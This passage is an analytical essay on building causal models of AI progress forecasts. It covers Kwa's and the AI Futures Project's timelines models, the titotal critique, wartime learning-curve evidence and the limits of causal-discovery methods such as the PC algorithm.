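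If an analyst calculates software efficiency from a capability score, and then uses compute and software efficiency to explain the same score, the arithmetic guarantees a perfect fit. That fit is no evidence that either compute or software efficiency affects capability.

Much of the growth in this remainder, which is called "algorithmic progress", may come from better data rather than cleverer training methods. Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Its training data included large amounts of artificial text on mathematics, programming and other skills that benchmarks test. Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they build copies of websites for models to practise on. If the gains do come from data, a model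 as large as GPT-4 would have been much worse with GPT-3's data.

This argument rests on experience of training models rather than a controlled measurement. The Qwen3 comparison is weaker than it looks because Qwen3's dataset was also larger, and training on more text takes more compute, so part of the gain came from compute. Data and methods also depend on each other. Problems with checkable answers are most valuable to a developer who can train models by trial and error, which works only if the starting model can already solve some of the problems. Data aimed at benchmarks may also raise scores more than it raises ability.

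An experiment could narrow this down. With compute held fixed, a developer could train four models, one for each combination of old or new methods with old or new data. But the share of the improvement credited to data might still depend on the order in which the analyst adds the two changes. Suppose the new methods alone improve performance as much as doubling compute would, the new data alone as much as a fivefold increase, and the two together as much as a 20-fold increase. Data then contributes a factor of 5 if added first and 10 if added second, so its share of the improvement on a logarithmic scale is either 54% or 77%.

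### Variables that someone could set

A cause in a causal model should be a variable that a person could set in one definite way. Otherwise do(X = x) has no single meaning, and the estimated effect mixes the effects of several interventions in unknown proportions.

"Compute" is too vague a variable to intervene on until the forecaster specifies whose compute it is and what it is for. Twice the compute could go to a larger final training run, more experiments, or longer answers to customers. "Training compute" is better, but a developer could double it by doubling either the size of the model or the amount of text. The intervention becomes definite enough to carry out if the forecaster also specifies that methods stay fixed and that the developer uses the best known balance between model size and text.

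"Effective compute" fails as a variable because it combines chips and methods, which have different side effects. More chips also let a laboratory run more experiments, while rivals may copy better methods. Effective compute can still serve as an intermediate step in the calculation if a given increase has the same effect on capability whether it comes from chips or methods. A forecaster can state and test that assumption.

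"Algorithmic progress" is the worst choice of variable because it is whatever progress remains after other measured inputs are accounted for, and nobody can set that directly. A forecaster who asks what would happen if algorithmic progress halved has to say what would halve it. The cause might be a loss of researchers, a shortage of chips for experiments, or an end to the supply of expert-written data, and each would affect the rest of the model differently. It is better to include researchers, chips for experiments and expert-written data in the diagram as causes of software efficiency.

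The test also applies to capability when capability is a cause, as in the feedback from AI to AI research. More practice on mathematics problems might raise a benchmark index without making a model much more useful to researchers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success inferred from the Epoch index with internal figures from two companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Those ratios are unreliable because the companies' tasks differ in kind from METR's, but Newsroom America reports that OpenAI itself found weaker performance on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. A feedback model that uses a benchmark horizon as the cause therefore needs a variable for how much useful research work the AI does, placed between the horizon and research output.

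### What laboratories disclose

Developers readily publish benchmark scores, prices and release dates. They disclose much less about the inputs.

| Input | Could someone set it in one definite way? | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, with methods and proportions fixed | Mostly estimates |
| Experiment compute | Yes, for a stated set of experiments | A few company accounts, otherwise estimates |
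| Training data | Yes, one dataset at a time | Little about the contents |
| Research staff | Yes, for stated roles | Estimates of headcount |
| AI systems working as researchers | Yes, for a stated model and budget | No published share of research spending |
| Software efficiency | No | A calculated remainder |

Commercial secrecy explains many of the gaps. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A causal model needs details of which inputs work best, and a competitor would want those details too.

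Outsiders usually estimate training compute in one of two ways. They multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trained on, and then by about six. Or they multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach. Either estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

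Random errors of that size make the effect of compute look smaller than it is. Suppose true compute varies across models with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, or a factor of two. A simple regression then recovers 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or about 74%, of the true effect, so an elasticity of 0.4 would be estimated as 0.29. If the regression also includes the date, and compute has grown steadily over time, it attributes some of the missing effect to the date. The forecaster would then underestimate how much a compute slowdown would matter, even if the causal graph were correct.

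## Writing down the possible causal structures

How much compute contributes also depends on the rest of the diagram. For example, if there is feedback, extra compute has a further effect that a diagram without the feedback arrow omits. Forecasters have published several models of AI progress as equations or simulation code. Redrawing them as causal diagrams shows, as missing arrows, which effects the modeller set to zero.

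Three of the older models make a useful sequence:

```
Biological anchors (2020)
    date → spending → training compute → effective compute → capability
    date → software efficiency → effective compute

Davidson's takeoff model (2023) adds
    capability → research tasks automated → research output → software efficiency

GATE (2025) also works out
    capability → economic output → investment → compute
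```

### From a brain-sized target to feedback

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an equally capable system. Her guesses ranged from the computation one brain performs while a person grows up to that of all the brains in evolutionary history. She then projected when a developer could afford that much, as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and better software reduced the amount needed. The median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, was about 2050.

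No arrow in this model leads back from capability, so software efficiency in 2040 is the same whether the AI systems of 2035 are useless to researchers or write all their code. Cotra took some of the numbers from past trends, such as the fall in chip prices, but had to guess how much computation would be enough, because nobody had built a brain-like system to compare it with.

Tom Davidson kept a target of this kind and added feedback from AI's contribution to AI research. He divided research on AI software and chips into many tasks, and assumed that AI could do 20% of them at one level of effective compute and all of them at a higher level. Between those levels, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows, which increases research output and therefore software efficiency. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median from 2053 (its figure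 for Cotra's model) to 2043.

The missing feedback doesn't explain why AI has advanced faster than Cotra's model implied because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. The numbers on the existing arrows were also too low. Compute and software efficiency both grew faster than Davidson had assumed, and with corrected figures his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. So correcting the inputs moved the forecast about as far as adding the feedback loop had.

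GATE models the source of AI investment in more detail. Suppose AI adds 1% to an economy of 100 trillion dollars, and investors put a fifth of the gain into chips. Those 200 billion dollars of compute a year would exist only because earlier AI was useful. In Davidson's model, spending grows at rates he chose, and it grows faster once AI passes a set level. GATE instead calculates the investment an imaginary planner would choose to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

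Because the planner looks ahead, expected capability affects spending today, much as expected inflation affects output in Lucas's model. Real investors may be more cautious or more enthusiastic than the planner, so this part of GATE describes how much they should invest, which may differ from how much they will. With GATE's median settings, AI reaches human level in 2034.

### The AI Futures Model

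The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 and a new model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. The new model keeps the feedback through AI research but does not use the human brain as a reference point for compute. The group explains that the original version of the model used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

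```
training compute, software efficiency → effective compute
effective compute → coding automation → number of experiments
effective compute → research taste → value of each experiment
staff, experiment compute → number of experiments
number and value of experiments → software efficiency
```

Research taste is skill at choosing what to try and learning from the results. If it has its own arrow in the causal graph, progress in the model can keep accelerating after AI does all the coding and chips are the bottleneck.

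The modellers supply the paths of compute and human staff as inputs, so no arrow in the diagram leads back to either. The August 2026 version has an arrow from capability to revenue but none from revenue to compute. It also omits automated research on chips, and it has no arrow for data because the modellers assume that data improves in proportion to software. Some of the numbers come from measurements, and the modellers describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

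The group's account of why its forecasts changed is a rare estimate of how much individual arrows affect a forecast. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the December model put the arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. About one year of the delay came from including experiment compute as a cause of software progress, which the old model had left out. Two came from weaker feedback before full coding automation. The feedback had been stronger in the old model partly because it had no diminishing returns to research and partly because of a bug. Slower assumed growth in compute and staff accounted for another year, and other changes in the settings accounted for the last.

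### Kwa's model in full

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see what drives a result. Thomas Kwa cut the number to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. The model consists of two equations:

```
S′ = ( L / (1 − f) )^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)
f  = σ( v · ( log(C · S) − log E ) )
```

S is software efficiency and S′ is the rate at which it rises. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. C · S is effective compute, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch index, and logarithms are natural. The arrow strengths are α for labour, ζ for compute and v for the effect of effective compute on automation, and β sets how much harder further progress becomes as software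 improves.

The labour term grows as AI takes over tasks. Suppose 100 researchers spread their time evenly over all tasks, and AI then takes over 40% of the tasks. The same 100 people now cover the remaining 60%, so each remaining task gets 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as much human labour. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks fast enough that they never delay the research, and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. The human tasks therefore limit how fast the research goes, and the labour term is multiplied by 1.67.

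Research output rises by a smaller factor than the time people have for each remaining task, because extra labour brings diminishing returns. If α is 0.25, automating 40% of tasks multiplies research output by 1.67^0.25, or about 1.14. Automating 90% gives people ten times as much time for each remaining task, which multiplies output by 10^0.25, or about 1.78. At 99% the factor is about 3.16, so going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by as much as going from zero to 90%.

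Dividing the top equation by S shows that software efficiency grows at a proportional rate equal to research output divided by S^β. If β is 0.5 and software efficiency has risen 100-fold, the same research output yields a tenth of the original growth rate. For software efficiency to keep growing fivefold a year at this β, research output has to grow by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.24, every year.

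Kwa assumes that labour doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold each year until 2029. With α at 0.25 and ζ at 0.65, this multiplies research output by 2^0.25 × 2.6^0.65, or about 2.21, each year, which is almost enough to sustain fivefold growth without any automation by AI. For 2030, Kwa assumes that labour grows only 10% a year and compute twofold, which lowers the multiplier to 1.61. To make up the difference, automation would have to shrink the share of tasks left to people almost fourfold each year.

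Kwa drew the uncertain values from these ranges, which he describes as educated guesses from other models and from asking around:

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
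| L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Grows 2.6-fold yearly until 2029, then from twofold in 2030 down to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

The median date for 99% automation is 2032. In most runs, software efficiency rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million by 2035, and research output by a factor of 300 to 3,000. Higher values of β and 1/v delay automation most, and the other parameters have modest effects. Labour's share matters little because AI help and compute both grow so fast that it makes little difference which gets more weight.

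A rough calculation shows how much 1/v matters. To go from 50% of tasks to 99%, effective compute has to grow about 1,000-fold if 1/v is 1.5, but about 240-million-fold if it is 4.2. At the present pace of 13-fold a year (2.6-fold for compute times fivefold for software), this takes 2.7 years in the first case and 7.5 years in the second. With middle values for 1/v and the starting share, the same arithmetic reaches 99% in late 2031, close to the result of the full simulation. So the forecast depends mostly on the assumed growth of effective compute and on one guessed arrow, from effective compute to automation.

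Kwa made several choices that he expected to delay the result, such as assuming that AI never automates every task and that tasks can't substitute for one another. One choice, having labour and compute multiply each other, works in the other direction because it means unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. In the AI Futures Model, labour and compute are slight complements, so a fixed staff eventually limits what compute can do. Kwa argues that the difference hardly matters because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant years.

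C stands for all compute, so the model can't represent a cap on training runs that doesn't also apply to experiments. The model also has no arrow from f through revenue to C, so Kwa's compute path is the same whether AI automates research quickly or slowly. That probably makes the fast simulation runs too slow and the slow ones too fast, which would make the published spread of dates too narrow even if the median is right.

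METR quotes Kwa's view that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Other models give similar dates, but they share most of his model's causal arrows, and he took many of his numbers from them. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that simplifying the model doesn't change the answer much than that the answer is correct.

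### How one arrow moves a date by two decades

Kwa left time horizons out of his model altogether, because the AI Futures Model depends so heavily on how they grow. In that model the next doubling of the horizon takes a certain increase in effective compute, τ, measured in factors of ten. Each later doubling takes d times as much as the one before:

```
increase needed for n doublings = τ · (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹)
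```

If d is 1, every doubling is equally hard. If d is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite after a finite increase in effective compute. As an illustration, the table shows the increase needed, in multiples of τ, if the horizon starts at one hour and a working year is about 2,000 hours.

| d | Horizon of one working year | 1,000 working years | Infinite horizon |
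|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 11 | 21 | Never reached |
| 1.08 | 16.6 | 50.4 | Never reached |

Lifland's median for d was 0.92. According to METR, this assumption alone can move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Few other settings could move it as much. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another modeller, replacing easier doublings with equal ones moved the date from 2029 to 2034.

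In the code, d is an ordinary parameter, and changing it adds no arrow between variables. But it changes how the horizon depends on effective compute so much that forecasts with d below 1 differ in kind from those with d above 1. A range for d of 0.9 to 1.1 includes models in which the horizon becomes infinite and models in which it nearly stalls. An average date from such a range mostly reflects how much weight the modeller gave to each side of 1.

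### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

The same kind of curve was central to a dispute in 2025. The simpler of the two *AI 2027* timelines models gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. That June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and published a long critique.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. titotal pointed out that the starting horizon doesn't appear in this sum, so an AI that could do only a nanosecond's work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do 15 minutes' work. The modellers answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how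 capable the AI already is. That causal claim is sensible and removes the absurdity, but it also makes the forecast depend on where today's systems are on the curve, which is hard to tell from the data. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

The modellers had a theoretical reason for the steeper curve. Task length is measured in human working time, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with finite resources, doublings must get easier at some point. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish when that point comes, and a forecast for the next five years depends on the timing. Lifland guessed that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months.

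titotal also found a fault in the feedback arrow. Run backwards, the model had AI making research slower in 2022 than it would have been with no AI at all. The modellers traced this to a bug in how they filled in the speed-up between the present (1.1 times normal) and the arrival of a superhuman coder (8.5 times). Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. They had meant to average only the part above 1, the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a speed-up of 1.87. Correcting this moved the median by about nine months. Together with corrections that another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted and a few of their own, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029.

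The modellers kept their position on most other points. titotal thought that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence for its structure. The modellers replied that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. Both positions seem reasonable, but a reader in 2025 who saw only the published spread of dates couldn't have known how much it depended on the choice of curve. titotal drew six curves through the same data, each with a plausible story, and their dates for superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to never.

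### The later revisions

Since the December 2025 release, the group has revised its forecasts about once a quarter. These are the median dates for an automated coder:

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the April change came from new parameter estimates within the same causal structure. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a revised version of METR's data, new models that continued the faster trend, and shorter estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

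In August the group changed the structure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added two other ways to set the target, company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers). They also made the model simulate training runs, because a better method has no effect on capability until someone trains an AI with it. This delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

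In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. This version only extrapolates a trend, so it can't show what would happen if compute or staff changed.

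All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for more confidence. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, noted that the paths for compute and staff hadn't changed since December, although he now expected more spending on AI.

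The newest revision, from 10 November 2026, is the largest. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even the group's most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of AI reaching that level before 2029.

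In Kwa's equation with α at 0.25, a 1.7-fold rise in research output requires 1/(1 − f) to reach 1.7⁴, or about 8.4. AI would then have to be doing 88% of research tasks, well above Kwa's January range of 25% to 50%. Either automation has increased very fast, or AI help raises output more than the equation predicts, or the 1.7 figure is too high.

In one method, the group kept the existing model and discarded every simulated run that didn't match the estimated speed-up. The remaining runs give a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. This filtering works well if the model's structure is right and only its parameter values were wrong. If the model is missing an arrow, the remaining runs are those in which extreme parameter values happened to reproduce the arrow's effect, and they may go wrong soon after the period they were matched to. Lifland and colleagues looked for the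 source of the error in both the parameters and the structure but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the case for a much earlier date relies heavily on METR's estimate but not on the filtered model.

### Drawing rival structures

A forecaster can avoid some of this trouble by writing down several structures before choosing any numbers. Suppose the question is what share of AI research tasks AI will do at the end of 2030. Three diagrams make a reasonable start:

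```
A   staff, compute → software efficiency
    compute, software efficiency → capability
B   everything in A, plus  capability → research output → software efficiency
C   everything in A, plus  capability → revenue → compute
```

The forecaster may well think that the loops added in B and C are both real. Drawing them separately shows how much each contributes, and a fourth diagram can then combine them. If all four diagrams give nearly the same forecast, the forecaster can use the simplest. If B and C give very different forecasts, the forecaster needs evidence about the two loops.

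Every missing arrow needs a reason, because leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing it. Omission fixes the arrow's strength at exactly zero, while a drawn arrow can have any strength, including zero. A modeller can test an omission by imagining that someone changes the cause while the other variables in the diagram stay fixed, and asking whether the effect would change before the forecast date. Omitting the arrow from revenue to compute is reasonable in a forecast one year ahead, because new data centres take time to build, but it is hard to defend in a forecast for 2030. A modeller may also omit an arrow for simplicity if a trial run with a plausible strength barely changes the forecast.

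The last step is to mark where the strength of each arrow comes from. "Measured" means that somebody changed the cause, or an outside event did, and somebody recorded the effect. "Inferred" means a calculation from data plus an assumption that could fail. "Guessed" means somebody's judgement. For the models above, the marks look roughly like this:

| Arrow | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI help → coding speed | Measured, with a known bias | METR found a 1.04- to 1.2-fold speed-up, but people who expected the most help were less likely to take part |
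| AI help → pace of AI progress | Inferred | METR's estimate for Anthropic |
| Effective compute → time horizon | Inferred, with the later shape guessed | METR's trend and estimates of compute |
| Capability → revenue | Inferred | Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index |
| Staff and compute → research output | Guessed | Kwa's ranges for α and ζ |
| Effective compute → share of tasks automated | Guessed | Kwa's range for v |

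The arrow from effective compute to automation is a guess, and it is one of the two things that most affect Kwa's forecast date. A modeller with a spare week should study this arrow, for example by recording which research tasks people hand over to AI as new models come out, rather than refine the estimate of labour's share.

Someone other than the modeller should check the marks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, finds that influential forecasting models lack independent validation and calls for outsiders to challenge the models' core assumptions. titotal's critique shows that such checks can find errors. One reader with the code found the faulty feedback arrow by running the model backwards, a test that the modellers hadn't tried before they published.

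## Finding out which way a cause runs

A causal diagram can be wrong because it omits an arrow or draws one backwards. A correlation between compute and capability is consistent with either direction, so the best evidence comes from changing one variable and seeing whether the other changes. Methods that infer the direction from existing data need more assumptions, several of which are doubtful for AI.

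### Changing a variable on purpose

A developer with 40 research teams could flip a coin for each team and give the winners twice the usual experiment compute for six months. The quality of a team's methods, its talent and its standing with investors can't affect the coin, so in the causal model the coin removes every other arrow into compute. If the winners then find clearly better training methods than the losers, the extra compute must have caused the difference, unless it arose by chance.

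This still assumes that the winners get nothing else along with the chips, such as more attention from managers. It also assumes that the teams don't copy each other's discoveries, because copying would shrink the difference. If no difference appears, six months may have been too short or 40 teams too few.

Randomising compute tests only the effects of compute. If better methods also earn a team more compute, this experiment can't reveal it, because random assignment stops methods from influencing how much compute a team gets. Testing the other direction of a loop means randomising the other variable, as researchers have done on a small scale in trials of AI assistance for programmers. But no company is likely to randomise a frontier laboratory's budget, so evidence at that scale has to come from changes that people made for other reasons.

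### Wartime production as a natural experiment

Economists have a similar problem with production and cost. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built, and researchers have since found the same pattern for many other products. Governments use this pattern to justify subsidies, on the theory that more production lowers costs. But lower costs also attract buyers, which raises production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American production in the Second World War to separate the two effects in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020).

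They started from a model by the economist William Nordhaus, in which Z is experience, meaning cumulative production:

```
cost       = c₀ · Z^(−b) · e^(−a·t)
production = D₀ · cost^(−ε) · e^(d·t)
```

Here b is the effect of experience on cost, a is the rate at which costs fall for other reasons, ε is how strongly buyers respond to lower costs, and d is the growth of demand for other reasons. If production grows exponentially, experience grows at about the same rate, and a plot of log cost against log experience has this slope:

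```
slope = −(a + b·d) / (a·ε + d)
```

Suppose that experience has no effect on cost, so b is 0, that a and d are both 5% a year, and that ε is 1. Costs then fall by 5% a year on their own, and production grows by 10% a year, half of it because the product keeps getting cheaper. The slope is therefore −0.5, and each doubling of experience appears to cut costs by 29%. A government that subsidised production because of this plot would not make costs fall any faster.

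Stopping buyers from responding to cost isn't enough to fix the estimate. With ε at 0, the slope becomes −(b + a/d), which is −1 in the example, even further from the true value of zero. The researchers also have to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, and they can't do that if the logarithm of experience rises in a straight line over time.

The war helped with both problems. Battlefield needs largely determined demand. The army grew from about 190,000 men in September 1939 to more than 1.4 million by the attack on Pearl Harbor, and in March 1942 the War Production Board dropped price from its criteria for placing contracts. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so it didn't follow an exponential trend. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example,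 began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car fell throughout, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

Lafond and his co-authors assembled three datasets, one partly from Ford's archives and another from a formerly classified handbook. They estimated how much changes in log cost depended on changes in log experience, allowing for a steady trend over time.

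| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Exponent on experience | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | −0.217 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 0.8% | −0.055 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven series from a set of ten | 0.8% | −0.106 | 7% | 54% |

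Production lowered costs, but a third to three-fifths of the decline would have happened anyway. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes production and other factors as contributing roughly equally.

The contract-price result is the weakest, because its exponent isn't statistically significant in the version shown here and the effect of experience disappears when each series has its own time trend. The other two datasets are more convincing, but the researchers had no product-level data on research and development. If research spending grew along with production, the estimated effect of experience includes some of the effect of research. Demand also wasn't entirely independent of cost, since a firm that performed well could hope for more orders and the military could sometimes choose the cheaper of two similar planes.

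The war also does not help measure how lower costs affect demand, because it largely removed that effect. Measuring it would require a change in costs with an outside cause, such as a sudden rise in the price of steel.

For AI, the equivalent would be a change in compute that was not caused by expected AI progress. A flood at a chip factory would qualify if it reduced some laboratories' compute more than others' for reasons unrelated to their ability. Export controls are less convincing, because governments tend to aim them at countries whose laboratories are advancing, and those laboratories may prepare for them.

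### What correlations can and can't distinguish

Without either kind of experiment, an analyst can check which correlations vanish when other variables are held fixed. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this is true among cases where the third has the same value.

Compute, capability and revenue could be causally linked in several ways. In one chain, compute raises capability, which brings in revenue. In the reverse chain, revenue pays for researchers who raise capability, and the higher capability attracts investors who fund compute. In a fork, capability is a common cause of the other two because it attracts both customers and investors. In a collider, compute and revenue are separate causes of capability. The table shows what each structure implies if all relationships are linear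 and the correlation of capability with each of the other two is 0.6.

| Structure | Correlation of compute and revenue | The same, at equal capability | Effect on revenue of giving a laboratory compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| compute → capability → revenue | 0.36 | 0 | Revenue rises |
| revenue → capability → compute | 0.36 | 0 | None |
| compute ← capability → revenue | 0.36 | 0 | None |
| compute → capability ← revenue | 0 | −0.56 | None |

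The chains and the fork produce the same correlations. In each, compute and revenue are related only through capability, so their correlation disappears among equally capable laboratories. In the collider, compute and revenue are unrelated overall but negatively correlated among equally capable laboratories, as compute and clever methods are on the list of notable models.

Causal structures are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. The two chains and the fork are equivalent to each other but not to the collider. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) gives the general rule for structures without loops. Equivalent structures join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes aren't joined.

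As the last column of the table shows, equivalent structures can imply different effects for the same intervention. A policymaker who wants to know whether extra compute would raise revenue gets different answers from the two chains, and no test of conditional independence can show which is right. With only two variables, these tests can never show which way the cause runs, because X → Y and Y → X are always equivalent.

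Adding arrows to a diagram also removes clues about which way they point. If a laboratory can rent out spare chips, compute affects revenue directly as well as through capability. Arrows then join every pair of the three variables, and no independence remains to indicate direction. Any of the six possible orders of compute, capability and revenue would fit the data. Realistic diagrams of AI progress have many arrows, so these methods may be unable to tell which way most of them point.

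### The PC algorithm

The best-known procedure for inferring causal arrows from independences in data is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose, for example, that compute and staff both raise capability, that capability brings in revenue, and that compute and staff are unrelated across laboratories. The algorithm receives only the data.

1. It joins all six pairs of variables with plain lines. It then tests each pair for independence, first with nothing held fixed and then with one other variable held fixed, then two, and so on. Compute and staff are independent with nothing held fixed, so it deletes their line. Compute and revenue are independent at equal capability, as are staff and revenue, so it deletes those lines too. Capability is still joined to each of the others.
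2. It looks at every pair of variables that share a neighbour but have no line between them. Compute and staff share capability, and the algorithm did not need to hold capability fixed to make them independent. Capability must therefore be a collider, so the algorithm draws arrows into it from compute and staff. It did have to hold capability fixed to separate compute from revenue, so capability isn't a collider between those two.
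3. It orients whatever else it can without creating a new collider or a loop. An arrow from revenue to capability would make capability a collider between compute and revenue, which step 2 has ruled out. The arrow must run from capability to revenue.

The algorithm has recovered the direction of every arrow, including the one between capability and revenue. No amount of data on compute, capability and revenue alone could have settled that direction, but adding staff as a variable created a collider, which let the algorithm determine it. When the algorithm can't orient some lines, it leaves them undirected, and the result represents a class of Markov-equivalent structures.

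*A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) lists the conditions as no loops, faithfulness and no hidden common causes. The last condition fails easily. Suppose that investor enthusiasm, which nobody has measured, increases spending on both compute and staff. Compute and staff are then correlated whatever the analyst holds fixed, so the algorithm keeps the line between them, finds no collider and can no longer orient any of the lines.

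A hidden cause can also produce a false arrow. Suppose chip deliveries affect compute, and investor enthusiasm still drives both compute and staff. Deliveries and staff are independent, but both are related to compute, so the PC algorithm treats compute as a collider. It then draws an arrow from staff to compute, even though staff don't affect compute in this example. A related algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), leaves open whether staff affect compute or a hidden variable affects both.

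Faithfulness means that variables are independent only because arrows are missing, never because two effects cancel. In the earlier example of a chip shortage, laboratories with less compute put more effort into software. If that effort exactly made up for the missing chips, compute and capability would be uncorrelated, and the algorithm would wrongly delete the arrow between them. Exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence in most systems, but it is less surprising where managers are trying to hit a target, much as a thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature by burning more fuel on cold days.

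The tests can also give wrong results, and Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, consider them arguably the most fragile part of the method in practice. One wrong result can cause errors in later steps. In the earlier chain from compute through capability to revenue, compute and revenue have a correlation of 0.36. With data from 20 laboratories, a standard test at the 5% level misses that correlation about two times in three. The algorithm then treats compute and revenue as independent with nothing held fixed. If it keeps the lines linking capability to each of them, it turns the chain into a collider and wrongly reports that revenue causes capability.

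Colombo and Maathuis found that even the order of the variables can change the result. They ran the algorithm on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in only 63 organisms, with the genes in 25 random orders. Each run kept about 5,000 lines. About 1,500 of these appeared in every run, but some 2,000 appeared in half the runs or fewer. When they compared the implied effects with experiments that switched genes off, some orders did much better than guessing and others did no better. Their modified algorithm removes the dependence on order, but it can't make up for too few cases.

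### Clues from noise and from changed conditions

Some methods can distinguish Markov equivalent structures because they use more than conditional independence. One family uses the shape of the random errors' distribution. Suppose a laboratory's compute is either above or below plan (+1 or −1), its luck with research ideas is either good or bad (+1 or −1), the two are independent, and capability is their sum.

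Subtracting compute from capability leaves luck, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the compute. The analyst can also predict compute from capability. The best straight-line prediction is half of capability. If capability is 2 or −2, this prediction is exactly right, but if capability is 0, it is off by one in either direction. The size of the error therefore depends on capability, which shouldn't happen if capability caused compute and the error were an independent influence. So the data favour the view that compute causes capability.

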